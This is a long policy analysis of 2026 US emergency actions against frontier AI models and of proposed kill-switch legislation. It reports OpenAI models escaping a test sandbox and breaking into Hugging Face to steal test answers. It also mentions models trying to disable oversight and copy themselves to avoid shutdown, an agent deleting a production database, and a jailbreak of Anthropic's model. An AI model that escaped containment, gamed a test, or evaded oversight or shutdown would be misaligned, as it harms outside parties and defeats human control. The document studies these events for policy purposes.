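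Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times (2026) reported that the letter required an export license "until further notice" for sending the models anywhere abroad or releasing them to any foreign person. Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, but did not describe the danger in any detail.

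Anthropic shut off both models that night and left its older ones running. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It thought that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop all new releases.

An administration official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But the later negotiations also dealt with Anthropic's safeguards. The company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government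 earlier access to future models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power for its research.

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic's foreign employees and the organizations on an approved list to use Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). In a letter of June 30, he removed the license requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it.

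It is still unclear how dangerous the jailbreak was. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all eight could write the same exploit. If that is right, shutting off Fable did little to keep the exploit from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but more than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals also asked the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

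Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He said CAISI was the office that assessed models (S&P Global, 2026). But Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were not enough for a model with Mythos's abilities.

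### The request to OpenAI

The government used a softer method with OpenAI. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened the model to about 20 companies. In its announcement of the preview, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

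After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model publicly two days later. A source described this as a green light from the administration, but a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 8.

The official was relying on the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that Trump had signed on June 2. It told agencies to design a voluntary system in which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other partners. The section on that system does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of new models. But the order left agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic ten days later.

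OpenAI was therefore formally free to refuse. But it had just seen what happened when Anthropic reportedly turned down a request, and that example could influence other companies without a second order. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

### How an export rule stopped a model inside the United States

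Commerce could act quickly because its rules let it privately inform one company that a particular export needs a license. These notices, called "is informed" letters, take effect without the public comment period that a new regulation usually requires. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department had often used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never this broadly.

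The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil as an export to that person's home country. An engineer in Ohio who gives a controlled chip design to a visiting French colleague has legally exported it to France. Lutnick's letter treated access to a model the same way. A developer that cannot tell which of its users are foreign therefore risks an illegal export every time it answers a prompt, and can avoid that risk only by cutting off all users.

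This reasoning is weakest where it treats access as a release of technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users see only the model's replies, never its weights or source code. The rules also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce could answer that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but distillation, like reconstructing source code, is a laborious way to recover technology that the user never received directly.

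Rozenshtein suggested another argument the government could make. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover replies that help someone build hacking tools. This would avoid the problem of access, because a developer clearly does release each reply to the user. However, the letter restricted the two models as a whole rather than only dangerous replies.

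Commerce's past advice also counts against it. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests members thought the department lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes a law just to remove doubt.

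The letter cited two legal grounds, and neither fits the order well. One is a regulation on exports that might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. A model with unusual hacking abilities could plausibly help them, but the order also covered a user in Canada with no connection to any government. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said this provision required. Kessler answered in July that "is informed" letters need no interagency review, but that does not settle whether the 2018 provision requires it.

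Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which left a court with much less reason to rule on that argument.

### Where the logic gives out

An export order stops a model in the United States only if the developer cannot tell foreign users from American ones. A company that checked passports or residence papers could block foreign users and keep serving Americans. The model would then remain available to American criminals and to anyone abroad who borrowed or stole an American's account. Developers that want to avoid a repeat of June now have a reason to build such checks, so the next order might restrict access less than the first did.

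Export controls are even less effective against a model used only inside the company that made it. The order could deny foreign employees access to the model, but citizens and permanent residents could keep using it. Rozenshtein noted that a control on the weights might even exclude some of the researchers the company needed to fix the problem. Commerce in effect acknowledged this on June 26, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5.

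OpenAI's July incident shows a limit of export controls. The system escaped during an internal evaluation, and the danger did not depend on the nationality of the staff running it. An export order might have reduced the number of staff working on the evaluation, but it could not simply have required OpenAI to end it.

The law also works poorly against models that anyone can download, because export rules exempt software that is already widely available. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might even have claimed this exemption for Fable. The exemption would more naturally fit a model whose weights were already public.

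### Two lessons for Congress

Ted Lieu concluded that the government needed a statute. When he introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, his office said Commerce had had to "awkwardly use an export law" and that the government should have clear authority and a clear process. He had signed the letter to Lutnick on June 18 with Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) contains their 12 questions, including what evidence the department had, who could restore access and by what criteria, and whether other developers would get similar letters.

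A statute could answer most of those questions in advance. Two of the letter's four signers, Lieu and Obernolte, introduced bills the next month that would authorize emergency orders. Obernolte's June draft had apparently lacked such a provision. The June controls may have prompted both bills, but OpenAI disclosed its incident the same week Lieu introduced his. Lieu cited both the incident and the restrictions on the two companies' models, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

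Anthropic also wanted a law. In its June 12 statement, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The other lesson is that the executive can already act, so Congress need not hurry. The order took effect within hours, the developer complied and strengthened its safeguards, and the restrictions ended in less than three weeks. A new law might have taken Congress years to pass and could hardly have worked faster in this case.

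The administration's comments were closer to this view. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, but he pointed to the voluntary order as the current framework and said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A White House official said agencies had finished the voluntary system by August 1, but they had not published its text when Rep. Ted Lieu's office published *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) five days later.

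In November Commerce issued a general rule on remote access, but it covered foreign data centers that supply computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also formally repealed a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list.

Critics worried that the June action had few limits. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at Commerce under President George W. Bush, said the administration's AI policy showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop. The order had no expiry date, and the letter did not tell Anthropic what it had to change. Judicial review was also limited, because the 2018 law exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which people normally use to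 challenge a federal agency in court. Challengers can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion did, but that case is usually harder to win.

The lack of a published standard also made it hard to rule out favoritism. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. The order followed a specific report about Fable, so these facts don't prove that officials were punishing Anthropic. But a developer that believed they were would probably be less willing to report its own problems to the government. Foreign customers had a related worry about a US "kill switch", and in July Secretary of State Marco Rubio asked American diplomats to push back on such talk.

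The episode is good evidence that the executive can stop a publicly available model for a few weeks when the developer complies, but much weaker evidence that it could stop a developer that went straight to court. If a judge agreed that access to a model is not an export, the government could lose its power to stop the model in the middle of an emergency. That is a strong practical reason for a statute, even for someone who trusts the administration.

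However, it may not persuade the administration, which might prefer a legally doubtful power with few conditions to a secure one with many. Even if Congress created a new emergency power, a future secretary could still use export law against models by sending another letter like Lutnick's, unless Congress added an exclusivity clause making the new statute the only lawful route for that kind of action.

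## The AI Kill Switch Act and the OpenAI incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Two days later, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917. They cited the breach and the June restrictions on Anthropic's models as reasons for the bill, but its text fits neither event well.

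### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face had announced on July 16 that an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human direction, had compromised its infrastructure. The public learned five days later whose models were responsible.

OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, which it never planned to release, could hack. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse dangerous requests and had left off the filters it uses in its products. The test environment was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI found no evidence that they had any wider aim.

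The models reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reported that the models also gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems and could have changed its private source code. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models and datasets. OpenAI later discovered that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services.

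Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its systems, and OpenAI's security team separately noticed the unusual activity. OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and tightened its testing controls, which slowed its research. It brought in outside reviewers, including METR and the security company CrowdStrike. By late July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report on what Fortune (2026) called the first significant autonomous AI hack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure.

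The companies apparently did all this without a government order. An emergency power would matter more if a developer could not stop its model or refused to.

Lieu and Moran did not write the bill in response to the breach. The draft that Lieu's office posted is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face said anything publicly. Moran had also introduced a bill in late June to require developers to report safety incidents, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. The breach drew attention to the existing kill switch bill, which helps explain why the bill is so poorly suited to the incident.

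### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that helps protect computer networks and essential services.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. To qualify, the company must also offer the technology to others, for example through a website or a programming interface, and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can qualify too, because the definition includes systems that incorporate a covered one. The bill exempts companies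 that offer a system only for personal, academic or noncommercial use.

A literal reading of the revenue test could exempt every new model. The $500 million must come from "such technology" in the previous year, and neither GPT-5.6 nor Anthropic's Fable 5 was on sale in 2025. The sponsors presumably meant a company's revenue from all its covered systems, and a court might well agree, but a developer fighting an order would have good reason to argue for the literal reading.

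CISA could settle it by rule. The bill requires the agency to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. Roll Call reported that CISA would also decide which security incidents count, but the bill's text does not give the agency that task.

### The duty to build a switch

Within the same 90 days, CISA would have to require each covered company to maintain four abilities:

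- stopping inference, which means stopping the model from processing requests and producing answers;
- ending users' access;
- suspending a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shutting the system down.

In writing these rules, the agency would have to consider whether to also require milder tools, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version, and whether using them could disrupt critical infrastructure. CISA would then have another 90 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply with the binding rules before the standards were published.

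Most of this should be fairly easy for a model that runs on the company's own servers. In June, Anthropic shut off two models within hours. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* warned that a kill switch might still be hard for developers to implement, and the difficulty would depend on how many other products ran on the model and how precisely CISA expected a company to limit it.

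### The four covered incidents

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". One of the four kinds is a system interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down. Another is conduct that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. A third is a system concealing an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.

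The fourth is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system that changes its own safety restrictions without permission, gains unauthorized access to its own weights, or disobeys instructions in a "high-stakes context".

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* called this a high bar, at least on paper. That is true of the second kind of incident, but the other three don't require any damage. Lieu's August op-ed, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch* (2026), described an AI agent that deleted a software company's entire production database in April and then admitted it should have asked first. If the agent ran on a covered model, the Secretary could plausibly call the deletion a loss of control, although few people would consider it a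 national emergency.

The main protection against overreaction is that the Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu described this as a rule to restrict first and shut down only if restrictions are not enough, but the bill does not require the Secretary to try a milder measure first. It also measures proportion against the incident, not against the harm that a shutdown would do to customers. CISA must consider critical infrastructure when it writes the rules on shutdown abilities, but the bill does not require the Secretary to do so when issuing an order.

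### Orders, appeals and fines

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither could veto it. The developer would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and notify users as far as practicable. The department would have to verify compliance, by inspecting the site if necessary, and report to Congress. The bill sets no deadline for that report.

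A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a company that used its full 48 hours could be offline for a week before the review ended.

The developer would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order, and it would not have to wait for the Secretary's answer. Appeals courts can ordinarily suspend an agency's order while they consider a challenge, and the bill does not take that power away. A suspension could matter more to the developer than the final ruling, which might take months. The bill gives a right of appeal only to the company that received the order, so a hospital that depended on the model would need another legal basis to sue.

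The bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order and up to $2 million a day for other violations, such as failing to maintain the required abilities. The Secretary could impose either fine only after giving notice and an opportunity for a hearing. An order to shut down a model would bind the developer immediately, but if the developer refused, the government's fastest option would probably be to have the attorney general ask a district court for an injunction.

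### Applying the text to the two events

The sponsors wrote in their announcement, from Congressman Ted Lieu's office, that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". The table compares those incidents with the four triggers.

| Covered incident | Anthropic's models, June | Hugging Face breach, July |
|---|---|---|
| Interference with a shutdown instruction | None reported | None reported |
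| At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | None reported | None reported |
| Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None reported | Unclear |
| Loss of control | Only on a very broad reading | Arguable |

The June case is easier to assess. Officials feared what people might do with Fable 5 after getting around its safeguards, but the bill has no trigger for a model that is merely dangerous. The bill also excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Amazon's researchers had found the weakness by testing the model. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws.

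The Secretary could argue that a model with broken safeguards is pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but a court would have good reason to reject that interpretation. It would make almost any successful jailbreak count as a loss of control. Because people jailbreak models all the time, the Secretary could order nearly any covered model offline.

The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because it began inside a test. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* concluded that the breach would fall outside the law, while TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* said more cautiously that it "may not itself qualify". The cautious reading is better because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and Hugging Face's servers were outside any environment that OpenAI controlled.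 The government could argue that the test legally ended when the models left the controlled environment.

OpenAI would have two good replies. First, the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define and which need not take place in a controlled environment. Second, the definition of loss of control depends on an unintended goal, and OpenAI gave the models the goal of solving the test. Arguably, only their method, breaking into another company, was unintended. The government could answer that stealing the solutions was a new goal. Both readings are reasonable, which is a serious defect in a law for emergencies, when officials have little time to debate definitions.

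Another problem is that the bill doesn't settle whether it covers the research prototype, which OpenAI had never offered to customers. The condition about offering systems to third parties, which Broadband Breakfast described as a limit on the systems covered, appears in the definition of a covered company. The definition of a covered system depends only on computing cost, so OpenAI might qualify through its commercial models and then have to obey an order about an internal one.

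Even if the bill had applied, an order on July 21 would have achieved little, because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion. A duty to preserve records would have helped investigators. The reporting duty might have been more useful, but it has the same exclusion for testing.

### How the sponsors describe the bill

Lieu has repeatedly described a broader power than the one in the bill. In his op-ed, he wrote that the Secretary could act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk". He told CNBC on August 6 that the government needed to be able to shut down a finished model if it turned out it "might have" such a risk (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Some supporters did the same. In *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, MacKenzie described federal authority to require a shutdown "in the face of catastrophic risks".

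The confusion may come from the section on shutdown abilities, under which CISA would have to consider requiring companies to have tools for responding to "a credible risk of a covered incident". But the sentence that authorizes the Secretary's order refers only to an incident that has occurred. The sponsors could remove the mismatch by adding the words about credible risk to that sentence, but that would give the Secretary much more discretion.

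Neither sponsor appears to have directly answered the objection about testing. Some exclusion makes sense because developers test models partly to find out whether they will deceive people or resist shutdown, and they would have a reason to test less if every such finding could lead to a government order. If the bill excluded only conduct that stays inside the test environment, it would keep most of the protection for testing and still cover the Hugging Face breach. It would also cover similar cases at Anthropic and Meta, whose models hacked other companies during cybersecurity tests. Lieu told CNBC that such hacks made the bill more urgent, but they raise the same problem with the testing exclusion.

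Lieu has been more direct about the bill's other limits, saying that as written it would not affect open-weight models. He also promised a stricter bill on what developers must do before they release a model. By late November he was drafting one on testing, auditing and disclosure, which could address some of the dangers the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out.

### The case for the bill

Supporters mostly argue that no law guarantees anyone can stop a dangerous system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said the bill would require the technical ability to shut such systems down and give the government authority to use it. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called a reliable off switch a "commonsense safeguard". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, pointed to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight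 and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown.

ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, supported the bill as a first step. Its US director, Connor Leahy, said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction. Calling the bill a first step is sensible, because it would do nothing to slow the development of more dangerous models.

Lieu bases his argument on comparisons with other products, pointing out that federal agencies order contaminated food off the shelves, pull hazardous toys from the market and recall unsafe cars. These are good precedents for letting an official stop the sale of a private company's product. However, those agencies can generally act on a defect before it has hurt anyone, so the comparison supports the power Lieu describes in interviews better than the one in his bill.

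### The case against it

Some critics doubt that a kill switch would work in an emergency. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an op-ed by a group of lawyers and technologists, describes a hypothetical rogue system that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its operators, making an order to the developer useless. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that companies were already building emergency brakes, but that researchers did not know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. DW added that even a mandatory switch would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies.

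This is a strong argument against relying on a kill switch alone, but a weaker one against having a switch at all. A switch could still stop a model that is helping criminals, or one that misbehaves without trying to avoid shutdown. Interfering with a shutdown instruction also counts as a covered incident, so the bill could let the government intervene at an early sign that a model was becoming hard to control.

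A second objection is that the switch itself would be dangerous. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the switch to a chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while guaranteeing the government access. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip the next year. The article argues that Congress would again be requiring a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers could exploit, and that banks, power grids and water systems would depend on it.

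The comparison exaggerates what the bill would change. The Clipper Chip gave the government a way into other people's communications, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would leave the controls with the developer, which can already switch off a model on its own servers. But a shutdown mechanism that is always ready would be an attractive target for a hostile government or a disgruntled employee, and CISA could increase the risk if its rules required a fast, simple switch with few people involved.

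The damage a lawful shutdown could cause is a bigger concern, and was also an objection to SB 1047. The AI Kill Switch Act requires notice to users only after the Secretary has issued an order. Moving customers to a backup or an earlier version could prevent most of the harm, and CISA would have to consider requiring companies to be able to do so. But CISA could decide against that requirement, and an earlier version would not help if it had the same fault. Requiring the Secretary to weigh the effect on users before each order would answer this objection better than the present text.

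CyberScoop also argued that foreign governments would hesitate to run American AI agents if developers had to keep a remote kill switch ready. Those governments had already learned in June that Washington could take American models offline. A statute might reassure them by setting conditions for a shutdown, or alarm them by making the power permanent.

The same article called revenue and computing cost poor measures of danger. In June, Anthropic found that its small Haiku 4.5 model could write the same exploit as Fable 5, which supports this point. The bill would not cover a start-up with an exceptionally dangerous model and little revenue until CISA changed the definition. Still, the thresholds exempt most small companies from building and documenting shutdown controls.

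Critics also feared that an administration would use the power against companies it disliked. The Next Web pointed out that the power would go to the Trump administration, which had barred Anthropic from federal use and called it "radical left" after the company refused to let its Claude models be used for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. In *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Charles (2026) raised the possibility that the government could shut down AI "on a whim".

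The Secretary would have to identify an incident, consult two other officials, report to Congress and defend the order in court, so "on a whim" is an overstatement. The June letter to Anthropic came with fewer safeguards. But the loss-of-control trigger is vague enough that a hostile Secretary could probably find a qualifying incident at any large developer, and the order would have no expiry date. The bill also lacks an exclusivity clause, so the government could still use export controls.

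## The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders and Anthropic's rival draft

The FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, addresses several objections to the AI Kill Switch Act. Its emergency orders would expire, and the government could issue them without waiting for an incident. The bill would also stop the government from using other laws, such as export controls, for the same purpose. However, it would delay most court challenges by up to 45 days, and it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which excludes most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026. Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would leave a model available until a judge ordered the company to withdraw it.

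### What the Secretary would have to find

Section 8 of the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives lets the Secretary suspend or restrict a model whose development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

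- give someone help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or a user.

The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk has to be close, but the harm can be further off. If a model can help someone design a virus today, the risk is arguably present even if an attack would take two years to prepare. That is sensible for biological weapons, but it leaves the word "material" as the main limit on the Secretary, and the bill sets no minimum probability for a material risk. One Secretary might think a 1 percent chance of 50 deaths was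 material, while another might require a 30 percent chance.

The June case would have been hard to fit into this definition. The government would have had to connect the jailbreak of Fable 5 to an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and one demonstrated exploit is weak evidence for that. Anthropic could also have argued that help with the exploit was publicly available, since eight other models could write it. The bill is unclear about whether help from other models counts as publicly available. It excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that it doesn't count. But the bill's clause on weapons refers only to help "that is not publicly available", without that qualification.

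The Hugging Face breach fits the bill's definition of catastrophic risk better, because it was a cyberattack and the definition has no exclusion for testing. The reported damage was far below $1 billion, but the Secretary would have needed only a material risk of a much worse incident to issue an order. The order could also have covered the research prototype if OpenAI had used enough computing power to train it. OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control within 72 hours.

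Before making a finding, the Secretary would have to consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint and could overrule. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing this kind of risk, the department would have to apply them to the model and include the results with the finding. A Secretary who never published methods would avoid that step, which gives the department a bad incentive not to publish them, even though it already has testers at CAISI.

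### What an order could cover

An order can apply to a whole model or to part of its use. The Secretary could cut off certain customers, prohibit one purpose, or restrict the model until the developer added a particular safeguard. The order must state the conditions for ending it and describe any fix that would remove the danger. Howard Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic did not explain what the company had to change.

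The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and its successors, and anyone else who knew about the order and helped the developer violate it, which could include a cloud company that continued to host the model. Unless the Secretary specified otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned or compressed ones, and any later model trained substantially on the original model's outputs.

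The rule on later models would stop a developer from copying a restricted model's abilities into a new one with a different name. It would not cover a Chinese company that distilled the model, because that company would not be working with the developer. Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, so an order against one model could also delay the developer's next several models.

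### A timeline of one order

Suppose the Secretary issues an order and the developer asks for a hearing at the last possible moment.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect immediately |
| 3 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| 10 | The developer applies for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, and a final order replaces it |
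| 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A provisional order would require only a "preliminary determination" of the risk. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer first and give it a chance to fix the problem, but could skip the warning if the danger was too imminent, after explaining why in writing. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. But the Secretary could choose the hearing officer, so the department would in effect judge its own order.

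The Secretary can issue a final order only after the hearing decision and while the provisional order is still in effect, which in this example leaves less than a week. The developer could argue that a final order issued on day 45 came too late because the provisional order lapsed that day, so a cautious Secretary would sign by day 44. Missing the deadline would be serious because the bill does not allow a second provisional order on essentially the same facts.

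The developer could also shorten the process by applying early, because a provisional order lapses seven days after the hearing decision if that comes before day 45. A developer that applied on day 1 would get a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would end by day 38.

The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Each can last up to 90 days, so a single renewal could extend this order to day 225. Every renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The expiry dates would make the Secretary reconsider regularly but could not prevent an indefinite shutdown. The bill also requires the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed, and to answer within 14 days when a developer asks for an order to be lifted.

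The June controls lasted 18 days. If Lutnick had issued a provisional order instead and Anthropic had waited until day 10 to apply, his decision would have been due on July 22, three weeks after he actually restored access. The hearing process would therefore help a developer most in a longer dispute.

The Secretary would have to send each order to the Senate Commerce Committee, the House Energy and Commerce Committee and both chambers' Judiciary committees, and report to them at least twice a year. The committees could not veto an order. The Secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, so millions of people could lose access to a model for six weeks without an official explanation.

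### Courts and penalties

The bill's most severe provision limits court review. No court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one, except to hear a claim that section 8 or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse without replacing it, apparently no court could ever decide whether the evidence had justified it. A Secretary who wanted to punish a company could therefore take its best model offline for up to 45 days with little risk that a court would intervene.

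The AI Kill Switch Act would let a developer go to an appeals court immediately, but its orders have no expiry date, so it is unclear which bill would protect a developer better. A company that expected a short, unjustified shutdown would probably prefer Lieu's bill, while one that worried about an order lasting for years might prefer this one.

The exception for constitutional claims may be narrow. It covers a claim that "this section" violates the Constitution, which might not include a claim that a particular order violated the company's freedom of speech. Courts usually hesitate to read a law as barring constitutional claims entirely, so a judge might allow the case anyway.

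Once an order was final, the developer could challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within 10 days. The judge could suspend or overturn the order only after finding it arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Under that standard, a judge decides whether the Secretary considered the relevant evidence and gave a reasonable explanation, not whether the Secretary was right. Judges can often pause a government action because the challenger will probably win, but the bill seems to require them to find the order unlawful first. In the example above, a company that sued on day 45 could be offline for 55 days before the court set a schedule.

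If a developer disobeyed, the attorney general could ask the same court to enforce the order. The judge would have to order compliance without requiring the usual proof of irreparable harm, and the developer could not challenge the validity of a final order in that case. This would be faster than enforcement under Lieu's bill. Besides the daily civil fines, anyone who willfully violated an order or directed others to do so could face prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. Prison would probably deter executives at a company with billions in revenue more than the fines would.

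### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other law would authorize such an action unless it expressly mentioned section 8, and a developer could sue to stop an official who ignored this rule.

The clause might have prevented Lutnick's use of export controls in June. But it applies only when the government acts "in substantial part" because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence and emerging technology. A future Secretary could cite the same grounds and say the danger was serious but not catastrophic. The government would then have more freedom to use an old law against a moderately dangerous model than against an extremely dangerous one.

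But a court would not have to accept the stated reason. It could consider what officials had told the company or the press, such as David Sacks's statement that the Fable jailbreak enabled a cyber weapon.

Congress can limit a president this way. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled against him, and several justices stressed that Congress had earlier declined to give presidents that power. An explicit prohibition would be stronger evidence of what Congress wanted than a decision not to grant the power. A president might still claim a constitutional power to respond to an attack, but the clause would make that claim harder to win. The president would also give up more under this clause than under any other part of the bill, which could make him less willing to sign it.

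### What states could still do

Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the intended targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children from it and set rules for their own agencies. The ban is much narrower than the June draft's three-year freeze on laws about AI development, but it has no end date.

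The word "new" could lead to a dispute, because California could argue that SB 53's requirements are already in force and therefore not new. The sponsors' summary contradicts that reading, but a court would give more weight to the text of the law.

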